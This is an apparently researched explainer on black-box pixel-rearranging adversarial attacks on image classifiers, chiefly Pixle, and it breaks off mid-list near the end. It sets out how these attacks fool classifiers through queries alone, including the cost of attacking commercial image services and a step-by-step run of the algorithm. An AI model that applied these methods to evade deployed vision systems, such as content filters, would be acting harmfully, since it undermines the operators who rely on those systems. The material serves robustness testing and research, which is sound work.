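# Black-box adversarial attacks that rearrange pixels, and how they differ from additive attacks

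## Black-box attacks on image classifiers: the terms and the setting

An adversarial attack on an image classifier deliberately changes an image so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Most attacks introduce colours that were not in the image, either as faint noise across all of it or by repainting a few pixels. A smaller group only moves or copies existing pixels. Both kinds can work in a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot inspect the classifier's internals but can submit altered images and observe how its answers change. The main example of a rearranging attack is Pixle (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022).

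### Images, classifiers and wrong labels

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers that give the strength of its red, green and blue colour channels. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers mostly divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers.

A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its label for the image is the class with the highest probability. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the output is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the classifier labels the image "cat".

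An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person would still label it correctly. The second condition matters because painting a picture of a cat entirely grey would also change the model's label, but would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. An attacker who tries thousands of candidate images cannot show each one to a person, so researchers limit the change numerically as a rough substitute for human judgement. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances commonly used to measure the change and acknowledges that none measures human perception perfectly.

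An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as "truck", and is therefore harder. Papers usually report results for both as an attack success rate, which is the share of originally correctly classified images that the attack causes to be misclassified within its limits. The rate excludes images the classifier already got wrong, because otherwise an attack that changes nothing would have a 20% success rate against a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

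### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each colour value in the image increases. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that a system offers ordinary users.

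A query is one image submitted to the model and the output returned. Black-box attacks are measured in queries because many deployed models limit how many a user may make. Papers do not always report queries, so their figures may need converting before two attacks can be compared. Pomponi and colleagues report "iterations" and mean single queries. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, use the same word for a round in which their search tries 400 new candidates, so their limit of 100 iterations comes to about 40,000 queries.

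Black-box attacks also differ in what they learn from a query. A score-based attack, such as Pixle, uses the class probabilities (or the raw scores from which the model computes them), while a decision-based attack uses only the winning label. Suppose a change to the image lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.62. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns very little. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often.

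An attacker can also avoid searching on the target by using a surrogate model (some papers call it a "substitute model"), which the attacker owns and can inspect. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to build adversarial examples against it, then submits them to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that examples built against one model also fool another. However, the attacker may need data, and sometimes queries to the target, to train a good surrogate.

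### Measuring the change

Suppose a four-pixel image has a red pixel (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a green pixel (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in the top row, and a blue pixel (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and a grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the bottom row. An attacker repaints the grey pixel orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). This raises its red value by 0.3, leaves its green value the same, and lowers its blue value by 0.4.

- The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels, here 1.
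- The L2 distance is the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.4.

A paper may count L0 in pixels or in colour values. Here, one pixel changed, but two of the image's twelve colour values did. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, as do Croce and Hein (2019) in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Carlini and Wagner had to relax this rule for a fair comparison with attacks that treated the channels separately. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) also sets its limit in pixels, and each changed pixel may take any colour. Pixle's figures are in pixels too. A limit of 30 pixels lets an attacker alter up to 90 values, while a limit of 30 values lets the attacker change all three channels in only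 ten pixels, or one channel in each of thirty.

Unlike L0, L2 and L-infinity distances depend on the scale of the pixel values. On the 0-to-255 scale, the same orange pixel has an L-infinity distance of 102. Many networks also shift and rescale the values before using them. The standard ImageNet model in the PyTorch software library, for instance, subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Distances computed before and after that step are not comparable.

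### The attacker's problem, and random search

The classifier assigns probability p(x, y) to class y on image x. The attacker starts from an image x with correct class y and looks for an altered image x′. In Pomponi and colleagues' formulation, an untargeted attacker tries to minimize p(x′, y), and an attacker with target class t tries to minimize 1 − p(x′, t). The distance between x and x′ must not exceed a bound ε, and the attacker can make at most Q queries.

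An attack succeeds when another class becomes more probable than the true class, so lowering the true class's probability is not always enough. With ten classes, the true class always ranks first if its probability is above 0.5. It never does below 0.1, because the other nine classes then share more than 0.9 and at least one of them must have more than 0.1. Between these values, the ranking depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. A true class at 0.30 ranks below another class at 0.35, but it ranks first if the remaining 0.70 is spread evenly over the other nine. Many score-based attacks therefore minimise a margin instead, defined as the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes, and succeed when the margin drops below zero.

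An attacker who had the gradient would know whether to raise or lower each colour value. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then slightly lowering each value and comparing the outputs. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, point out that the basic version of this method takes two queries per value. For a 32 × 32 colour image, a single estimate takes 6,144 queries. Practical methods use approximations that need fewer queries, or do without the gradient.

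In random search, the attacker makes a random change to the current image, submits the result, and keeps the change only if the objective has fallen. Nearly all of the method's power comes from this rule about what to keep. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows this for a simplified case. The image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 would help the attack, and the attacker alters 20 at a time and needs at least 10 of them to be helpful. An attacker who moves at random and accepts every step can expect at most about one success in 70 million steps. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping only improvements takes about 300 steps. This model assumes that every helpful pixel contributes the same amount regardless of the others, which is simpler than how real classifiers behave. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) predicts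 that the objective will have many separate low points whenever the classifier is nonlinear, as neural networks are, and a search that never accepts a worse image can get stuck in a shallow one.

### New colours or rearranged ones

None of this settles which changes the attacker may propose. In an additive attack the attacker is free to introduce pixel values that do not come from the image. The attack can be dense, changing many pixels slightly, or sparse, changing few pixels by any amount. In a rearranging attack the altered pixels take only values already present in the image, by swapping or copying. (The word "additive" can mislead here. One can always subtract the original from the altered image and call the difference a perturbation, and that holds for a rearranged image too. What differs is where the new values come from.)

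The four-pixel image shows how differently the distances treat these changes:

| Change to the four-pixel image | L0 (pixels) | Colour values changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, dense: add 0.02 to every value | 4 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Additive, sparse: repaint the grey pixel orange | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rearranging: copy the red pixel over the grey one | 1 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
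| Rearranging: swap the red and grey pixels | 2 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Swapping two pixels keeps the image's colours but moves them, while copying a red pixel over a grey one leaves two red pixels and no grey one. Both changes are small in L0, which counts the pixels changed, but large in L-infinity, which measures the largest change to any pixel value. A common L-infinity limit for dense noise is 8/255, or about 0.03. Researchers therefore generally judge rearranging attacks, like sparse additive ones, by the number of pixels they change.

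Restricting an attack to colours already in the image shrinks the search. An attacker repainting one pixel of a 32 × 32 image chooses among 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million colours, or some 17 billion possibilities. Copying one pixel onto another leaves 1,024 × 1,023 possibilities, or about a million. However, the most damaging colour may not be in the image. Strong sparse attacks tend to push each channel of a repainted pixel to 0 or 1, and a photograph in muted tones has few such pixels.

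Adversarial attacks on image classifiers began with dense noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Black-box attacks on a handful of pixels followed a few years later. The usual reference point is the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, from October 2017, although *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) had already changed labels by strongly altering a single randomly chosen pixel in low-resolution images. Pixle, published in February 2022, concluded that an image usually contains all the pixels needed to misclassify it. Its opening illustration is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue songbird,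 that a network labels "vase" after one pixel has changed.

### The three datasets

Experiments on these attacks mostly use three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 very small colour images in ten classes, such as "cat" and "truck". TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and its images are twice as wide and tall as CIFAR-10's. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, so researchers normally shrink each one and crop it to a central square of 224 × 224 pixels. The attacks generally work on that square rather than the original photograph. A few papers use slightly different dimensions; Su and colleagues, for example, resized ImageNet pictures to 227 × 227.

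| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Pixels | Colour values | 50 pixels as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 4.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 150,528 | 0.1% |

When a test uses a fixed number of images, the number per class falls as the number of classes rises. Pomponi and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, which is 100 per class on CIFAR-10, five on TinyImageNet and one on ImageNet. Their ImageNet success rates are therefore averages over many kinds of object, and can't be used to compare how easy individual classes are to attack.

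## Deciding what the attacker may know and may change

Anyone testing an image classifier against attacks must decide how much of the model's output the attacker sees and which changes to the image are allowed. Both choices heavily affect success rates, so success rates alone aren't enough to rank two attacks tested under different rules.

### What the attacker sees

Commercial image services differ in what they return and what they charge. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses three of them to illustrate levels of access. Clarifai's detector of images unsafe for work returned a probability but cost at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top classes, which did not add up to 1. Google Photos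 showed labels without scores.

Ilyas and colleagues then ran targeted attacks with dense noise against an ImageNet classifier. An attacker who saw every class probability succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, the attacker succeeded on 93.6%, and the median rose to 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, the attacker succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Going from all the probabilities to the label alone thus lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points but raised the median query count by a factor of more than 200. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone.

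The middle level, where the service returns scores for the k most likely classes, is probably the most common in practice and the least studied. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by what each assumes about the attacker and found only one designed explicitly for this level. They built a second by adapting the Square Attack, a strong random-search attack that normally uses the scores of all classes. In targeted tests where the attacker saw only the top class's score, their version beat the existing attack but did worse than an attack that used labels alone. An attacker can always ignore the score, so seeing it can't make the best possible attack weaker. The result therefore shows that the algorithms for this level are poor, and a classifier that survives them may still be vulnerable.

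Query limits also vary with the situation. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave that hides its weights. That attacker can query the model as often as they like. An attacker who uses an online service faces rate limits, charges and the risk of attracting attention. Some attackers can't query the target at all before they submit the final image, so they have to rely on a surrogate model.

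An attacker who builds adversarial examples on a surrogate ImageNet model and submits them to another ImageNet model is in effect using the target's training data, even without ever having handled it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify surrogate attacks by how closely the surrogate's training data matches the target's. They think the most realistic case may be an attacker with plenty of data that is only loosely similar, and they found little work on it. NIST uses "grey-box" for attackers between white-box and black-box, such as one who knows the model's architecture but not its weights, or who has data distributed like the training set. By that standard, many attacks that their papers describe as black-box are grey-box.

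A fair comparison gives both attacks the same access to the target's outputs, the same number of queries and the same surrogate model, if any. Some papers give their new attack a surrogate and compare it with an older attack that has none. In one such case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack a surrogate too, and the claimed improvement disappeared.

### Why Pixle needs a probability

Pixle proposes a rearrangement, submits the image, and keeps the change only if the probability of the true class falls. If the attacker sees only the predicted label, there is no basis for keeping or rejecting a change that doesn't flip the label. The search then succeeds only if a single proposal flips the label, which makes it no better than blind guessing.

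An untargeted Pixle attack needs only the top label and its score, not the whole list of probabilities. The attack starts from a correctly classified image, so the true class remains the top class until the attack succeeds. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because Pixle only checks whether one is lower than another. They do need enough decimal places, because if a service rounds to two, a fall from 0.704 to 0.701 looks like no change.

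A targeted attack is more demanding because it has to track the probability of the target class. If the target for a photograph of a cat is "truck", that class may not be among the top five. When a service returns only five scores, a targeted Pixle attack can't measure whether its changes make "truck" more likely until "truck" enters the top five.

Testers are likely to use the version of Pixle in Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for PyTorch. This version takes the model's raw scores for all classes and converts them into probabilities. To simulate a service that returns only the top score, a tester would have to rewrite that part of the code.

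Attacks that work with labels alone need a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to each candidate many times and measure how well the target label persists, which is one reason their query count is so high. Most label-only attacks also start from an image that already has the wrong label and make it more like the original. A rearranging attack could do the same by starting from a thoroughly scrambled copy and putting pixels back, but that would be a different algorithm from Pixle.

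### Swapping and copying

The second choice is which changes to allow. "Moving pixels" can refer to four operations, and results for one don't necessarily apply to the others.

Swapping an image's pixels any number of times only rearranges them, so the colour histogram (a count of how many pixels have each colour) does not change.

Copying one pixel over another changes the histogram. Despite the word "rearranging" in its title, Pixle copies by default. Pomponi and colleagues recommend copying when the altered image should stay close to the original, and swapping when speed matters more. Copying a patch of nine pixels changes at most nine pixels, while swapping it with nine others changes up to 18.

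Torchattacks has no option to swap pixels. It always copies colours from the original image, even after many rounds of changes, so a colour that the attack has overwritten everywhere can still return later. Testing how a classifier responds to true permutations therefore requires modifying the code, and results from the default settings shouldn't be reported as results about permutations.

### Warping an image smoothly

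In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues observe that shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large L2 distance from the original, although the picture looks the same to a person. Their attack, stAdv, therefore bends the image slightly. It gives every pixel of the new image a small displacement, a pair of numbers that determines where in the original to read its colour. Together these displacements form a flow field.

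The displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, so the attack has to interpolate by taking a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. If a black pixel (0) sits next to a white one (1) and the attack samples the colour three tenths of the way from black to white, the result is 0.3, a grey that was in neither pixel. A warp can therefore create colours that the image didn't contain, so it isn't strictly a rearranging attack.

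The attack chooses the flow field f by minimising

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term is low when the classifier gives the target label. The second sums the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, and τ sets its weight. Moving the whole image by the same amount therefore adds no penalty, while moving one pixel without its neighbours adds a large one. Xiao and colleagues solve the problem with gradients from the target model, so stAdv is a white-box attack. Its success rates, above 98% on CIFAR-10, don't measure what an attacker could do through queries.

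Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that flow-based attacks on images of handwritten digits and on photographs tended to shuffle pixels locally in a few regions, whatever the value of τ, rather than bend the object's shape as a whole. They suggest this happens because shuffling nearby pixels is already enough to fool the network where colours change sharply, and because nothing in the objective describes a change of shape, such as a rotation. Their evidence is visual, and they did not count how many pixels had effectively changed places. If they are right, though, a "smooth" warp is in practice closer to a short-range rearrangement than its description suggests.

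People often notice these warps. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) showed viewers an original image next to a second image and asked whether the two were the same. Viewers said yes 87% of the time when the images were identical, but only 51% of the time when the second was a stAdv image. When Aydin and colleagues warped only the colour information and left each pixel's brightness in place, the figure rose to 78%. The study used only ten original images, but it shows that an attack can leave visible distortions even when it takes all its material from the image.

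### Transporting brightness

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) treat brightness as a quantity that the attacker can move from pixel to pixel. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving brightness. It equals the smallest possible sum of Π_ij · C_ij, where Π_ij is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and C_ij is the cost of moving one unit between them, which depends on how far apart they are. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its original brightness, and the amounts arriving must add up to its new brightness.

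Wasserstein distance ranks changes very differently from L-infinity distance. Wong and colleagues give the example of a row of six pixels. Shifting a black-and-white pattern one pixel to the right produces the largest possible L-infinity distance but a small Wasserstein distance, because the brightness moves only a short way. Turning every pixel slightly greyer produces a small L-infinity distance but a large Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move halfway across the image.

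The attacker can also move part of a pixel's brightness. Moving 0.1 from a pixel at 0.8 to its neighbour leaves the first pixel at 0.7, so transport, like warping, produces new values. The attack only moves brightness to nearby pixels, to keep the computation manageable. It is a white-box attack that uses gradients.

The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1, which is equivalent to moving 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel. Later work found problems in the definition and in the search.

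Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, pointed out that the definition used by Wong and colleagues rescaled both images to the same total brightness before comparing them. The distance between an image and a uniformly dimmed copy was therefore zero. When Hu and colleagues divided every pixel value by 30, a model trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of a test set of handwritten digits. Their corrected definition requires the altered image to have the same total brightness as the original, and every value to stay between 0 and 1. The flaw in the earlier definition doesn't account for the fall to 3%, because the attack of Wong and colleagues restored the original total brightness even though their definition didn't require it.

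The attack also clipped values to the valid range after enforcing the distance limit, and clipping can push an image over that limit. This rarely mattered at first, because the attack often used less than half of the allowed distance. Hu and colleagues developed stronger attacks whose clipped images exceeded the limit by 50% on average, so they enforced the distance limit and the valid range together.

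*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) also required the original and altered images to have equal total brightness, and replaced the approximate search with a more exact one. At a radius of 0.005, the new attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, while the earlier attack left it at 65.6%. These classifiers are therefore sensitive to much smaller movements of brightness than the original result had indicated.

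| Operation | Values all come from the image | Histogram stays the same | Total brightness stays the same | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pixels changed (L0) |
| Copy (Pixle's default) | Yes | No | Not usually | Pixels changed (L0) |
| Smooth warp | No | Not usually | Not usually | Smoothness of the flow field |
| Transport (corrected definition) | No | Not usually | Yes | Wasserstein distance |

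### Shuffling inside a surrogate

A search for "permutation attack" also turns up methods that don't move any of the image's pixels. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) describes one that addresses a weakness of surrogates. Adversarial examples built on a convolutional network often fool other convolutional networks but rarely fool vision transformers. Convolutional networks analyse an image through small local windows, while vision transformers relate distant parts of the image from the start.

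Wu and Luo add a step to the convolutional surrogate that shuffles some of the values in its feature maps, the grids of intermediate results that the network computes from the image. One version shuffles them at random, and the other swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. The shuffling mixes information from different places and makes the surrogate behave a little more like a transformer. The attacker then calculates gradients through the altered surrogate and uses them to add noise to the image.

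The altered image that reaches the target contains ordinary dense noise, with no value changed by more than 8/255. The method improved transfer to all 14 target models tested, but it is an additive attack that relies on a surrogate, so a defence that stops it may have no effect on Pixle.

### A classifier with four pixels

A small example shows what these rules allow. Take a greyscale image with four pixels, x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are w = (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). The score is

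0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1

The classifier is right while the score is positive and wrong once it is negative.

If the attacker swaps pixels i and j, position i gains x_j − x_i and position j gains x_i − x_j. The score therefore changes by

w_i(x_j − x_i) + w_j(x_i − x_j) = −(w_i − w_j)(x_i − x_j)

Swapping the first and last pixels changes the score by −(1 − (−1)) × (0.9 − 0.1) = −1.6, which brings it to −0.5, and the classifier makes a mistake. Copying pixel i over pixel j changes the score by only w_j(x_i − x_j), so copying the first pixel over the last lowers the score by 0.8, to 0.3, and the label does not change.

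An attacker who can choose any values would set the first pixel to 0 and the last to 1, which gives a score of −0.7. An attacker limited to noise of equal size on every pixel would lower the first two pixels and raise the last two. Noise of size ε lowers the score by 3ε because the sizes of the weights add up to 3, so ε has to exceed 1.1/3, or about 0.367.

| Change | New image | Score | L0 | L-infinity |
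|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first pixel over the last | (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Swap the first and last pixels | (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9) | −0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Replace both with the best values | (0, 0.8, 0.2, 1) | −0.7 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Noise of size 0.37 on every pixel | (0.53, 0.43, 0.57, 0.47) | −0.01 | 4 | 0.37 |

The swap changes half as many pixels as the noise, but its L-infinity distance is more than twice as large. With travel measured in positions, the swap moves 0.8 of the total brightness of 2.0 across three positions, so its Wasserstein distance is (0.8 / 2.0) × 3 = 1.2, which is 12 times the limit of 0.1. The same kind of swap has a much smaller Wasserstein distance in a larger image. In a 32 × 32 greyscale image with an average brightness of 0.5, swapping a white pixel with a black one 20 positions away gives a distance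 of only about 0.04.

The example also shows why an attacker needs the score. All six possible swaps lower the score, but only swapping the first and last pixels changes the label. An attacker who sees scores might swap the first and third pixels, see the score drop from 1.1 to 0.05, and keep the change. Swapping the second and fourth then brings it to −1.0. An attacker who sees only labels would have no reason to keep the first of these swaps, because it doesn't change the label.

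According to the formula, a swap has the most effect when the two pixels differ greatly in colour and the classifier gives their positions very different weights. This fits Sun and colleagues' suggestion that local shuffling works best where colours change sharply. In a colour photograph each pixel has three values, and the effects of the three channels add up. Real networks aren't linear, though. Their gradient can replace the weights in the formula only for small changes, and swapping a dark pixel with a bright one is a large change. So the formula helps explain what a rearranging attack exploits, but it won't reliably predict which swap will succeed against a particular network.

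### Why replacement is at least as strong

We can also write a rearrangement as a perturbation added to the image. In the example, the swap adds (−0.8, 0, 0, 0.8). Rearranging and additive attacks therefore differ only in which perturbations the attacker may use.

Suppose an attacker may change at most k pixels. Every permutation within that limit is also something a copying attacker could do, because each changed pixel takes a colour from the original. Every result of copying is in turn a legal k-pixel replacement, because a replacement attacker may use any colour, including those already in the image. The three sets of possible images are nested, and the best result in a larger set can't be worse than the best in a smaller one. For the four-pixel classifier, the lowest scores are:

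| Pixels changed, at most | Permutation | Copying | Free replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.85 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

(A permutation can't change exactly one pixel, which is why the first entry is simply the original score.)

The argument holds for any classifier and any objective, so an ideal replacement attack is at least as strong as an ideal rearranging attack with the same k. If Pixle succeeds on an image where a replacement attack with the same k fails, a successful replacement existed and the replacement attack didn't find it. Pixle's advantage in such a case is a more efficient search, which is quite plausible because copying gives the attacker far fewer options to try. It doesn't show that classifiers are especially sensitive to rearrangement.

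The argument applies only when k is the same for both attacks, and published comparisons don't always meet that condition. Pomponi and colleagues allowed the one-pixel attack to change five pixels, while Pixle changed between 20 and 156 on average, depending on the dataset and network. Some of the difference in success may be because Pixle was allowed to change more pixels.

A rearrangement may also be harder to notice. A copied colour already appears in the picture, whereas a free replacement can put a pure green dot on a grey road. But a white pixel copied from a cloud in the same photograph would still stand out on that road. Software that compares colour histograms before and after the attack would miss a swap, although it could detect a copy. Pomponi and colleagues describe the changes as negligible to the human eye, but they counted the changed pixels and did not test the images on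 viewers.

Rearrangement and dense noise can't be ranked by how much they let the attacker change, because each allows changes that the other doesn't. Swapping two very different pixels breaks an L-infinity limit of 8/255, while noise within that limit generally creates colours that the image didn't contain, which rearrangement can't do. A classifier can resist one attack and fail against the other, so a test has to cover both.

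Rearrangement also has limits that a better search cannot overcome. If every pixel in an image has the same colour, swapping or copying pixels returns the original image. So does warping, because the average of identical colours is the same colour. Free replacement can still change such an image, and so can transport, which makes one pixel darker and its neighbour brighter. Photographs with large plain areas are close to uniform, and Pixle wastes many of its queries on them by copying pixels onto others of almost the same colour.

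Permuting an image's pixels can't fool a classifier that uses only the colour histogram, because the histogram stays the same. Pixle's default setting can fool it, because it copies pixels over others and so can change the histogram. For example, if the classifier labels an image "night" whenever more than half of its pixels are dark, and 513 of an image's 1,024 pixels are dark, copying one bright pixel over a dark one leaves exactly half dark and changes the label.

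## Running a pixel-rearranging attack step by step

Pixle repeatedly copies a few randomly chosen pixels to other places in the image, queries the model, and keeps the copies that make the true class less probable. The details differ across the two papers on Pixle and the library version that testers are likely to use, and some of the differences affect results.

### One candidate image

The attack begins with a query on the unaltered image, which gives the starting probability of the true class. It then makes and judges each candidate in the same way:

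1. Pick a rectangle of adjacent pixels at random. This is the source patch, and four numbers define it: the column and row of one corner, the width, and the height.
2. Assign each pixel in the patch a destination somewhere in the image.
3. In a copy of the current image, overwrite each destination with the colour of its source pixel. All three channels move together.
4. Submit the result to the model, which costs one query.
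5. Compare the probability of the true class with the lowest value so far. If the new value is lower, this candidate becomes the best so far.
6. Stop if the model's label has changed.

The usual rule picks a random destination for each pixel separately, so the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 patch scatter across the picture rather than moving as a block. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a typical candidate has several specks of much the same colour in different places. Two pixels can land on the same destination, in which case only one survives.

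A patch near the border may stick out of the image. Pomponi and colleagues move such a patch back inside. In a revised description of the attack, Pomponi, Dántoni and colleagues (2023), in *Rearranging Pixels Is a Powerful Black-Box Attack*, instead discard the positions that fall outside, which makes patches near the border smaller. (The same paper introduces Wixle, a version that uses the model's gradients to choose the pixels.)

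For an untargeted attack, the objective is the true class's probability, p(x′, y). For an attack targeting class t, it is 1 − p(x′, t), and the attack stops only when t becomes the top class.

Neither objective accounts for the strongest competing class, so Pixle sometimes keeps the worse of two candidates. Suppose the first candidate lowers "cat" to 0.45 and raises "dog" to 0.40, while the second lowers "cat" to 0.43 and spreads the remaining probability roughly evenly over nine other classes. Pixle keeps the second, although the first is much closer to being misclassified. An attack that minimises the margin would keep the first.

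A candidate can be misclassified without lowering the objective. If the probability of the true class, "cat", rises from 0.40 to 0.41 while that of "dog" rises from 0.39 to 0.42, the predicted label changes to "dog". An implementation therefore has to check the label of every candidate, including those it would otherwise reject.

### The two schedules

Pomponi and colleagues describe two ways of organising the search, which differ in when a good candidate becomes the new starting point.

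Restart-Iterative runs R restarts of up to T candidates each. All candidates within a restart begin from the same image, and the best one becomes the starting image for the next restart. The name "restart" is slightly misleading, because the search never goes back to the original image. The attack makes at most R × T queries after the initial one. At most R candidates contribute to the final image, so with nine-pixel patches and 100 restarts, the attack can change at most 900 pixels.

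Iterative has a single loop. As soon as a candidate lowers the objective, it becomes the current image, and the next candidate builds on it. This is the plain random search that many other attacks use. Restart-Iterative becomes identical to Iterative if each restart has only one candidate and a failed restart leaves the image unchanged.

Pomponi and colleagues expected Restart-Iterative to need more queries, because it discards every improvement except the best in each restart. They expected Iterative to be faster but to risk getting stuck, because it accepts any improvement. Their test on a CIFAR-10 network, copying one pixel at a time, supported the second expectation. Iterative succeeded on 92.4% of images with a limit of 1,000 candidates and on only 94.3% with 10,000, so it still failed on most of the images it had missed at the lower limit. Restart-Iterative reached 98.2% with 100 restarts.

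The candidates within a restart of Restart-Iterative also don't depend on one another, so a tester who runs the model locally can submit them all in one batch, which is much faster on a graphics processor. Iterative can't do this because it needs the model's answer to each candidate before it can make the next. Batching wastes some queries in the last restart, because the model also processes the candidates that come after the successful one.

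### A worked example

Consider a 4 × 4 picture of a red barn between sky and grass, with S for a sky-blue pixel, R for red and G for green:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | S | S | S | S |
| Row 2 | S | R | R | S |
| Row 3 | G | R | R | G |
| Row 4 | G | G | G | G |

The attack below uses Restart-Iterative with two candidates per restart and source patches one pixel high and two wide. The probabilities are made up for the example. Each image is written as four rows, from top to bottom, and L0 is the distance from the original image.

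| Image submitted | Rows | "Barn" | Strongest other class | Decision | Queries so far | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SSSS, SRRS, GRRG, GGGG | 0.80 | 0.08 | Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| Restart 1, candidate A | SSSS, SSRS, GRRG, GGGS | 0.66 | 0.17 | Best so far | 2 | 2 |
| Restart 1, candidate B | SSSR, SRGS, GRRG, GGGG | 0.58 | 0.25 | Replaces A | 3 | 2 |
| Restart 2, candidate C | SSSR, SRGS, GSRG, GRGG | 0.63 | 0.21 | Reject | 4 | 4 |
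| Restart 2, candidate D | SSSR, SRGS, GRGG, GGGG | 0.41 | 0.47 | Label changed, stop | 5 | 3 |

Candidate A copies the two leftmost sky pixels of row 1 onto a barn pixel and a grass pixel. This lowers the probability to 0.66, so the attack stores A. Candidate B starts again from the original picture and copies a green and a red pixel from row 3 onto a barn pixel and a sky pixel. This gives a lower probability, 0.58, so the attack stores B instead and permanently discards A's changes.

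The second restart begins from B. Candidate C takes its source patch from columns 3 and 4 of row 2. The pixel in column 3 is now green, but the attack copies red because it reads source colours from the original picture. C's score of 0.63 improves on the original picture's score but not on the current 0.58, so the attack rejects C.

Candidate D copies two green pixels from row 4 onto columns 3 and 4 of row 3. The destination in column 4 was already green, so only one more pixel changes and L0 rises from 2 to 3. The label changes because another class scores 0.47, above the 0.41 for "barn".

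The iterative version would have differed from candidate B onwards, because A would have immediately become the current image. B's two copies would then have been applied on top of A's, for an L0 of 4. The resulting image isn't in the table, and its probability can't be calculated from those of A and B, because the effects of separate changes don't simply add up in a real network.

Reading colours from the original image also makes changes hard to undo. A changed pixel returns to its old colour only if a later candidate happens to copy that colour onto it. The number of changed pixels therefore tends to rise each time the attack keeps a candidate.

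### The five destination rules

Pomponi and colleagues define five rules for assigning destinations:

- The random rule picks any position in the image with equal probability, except the pixel's own.
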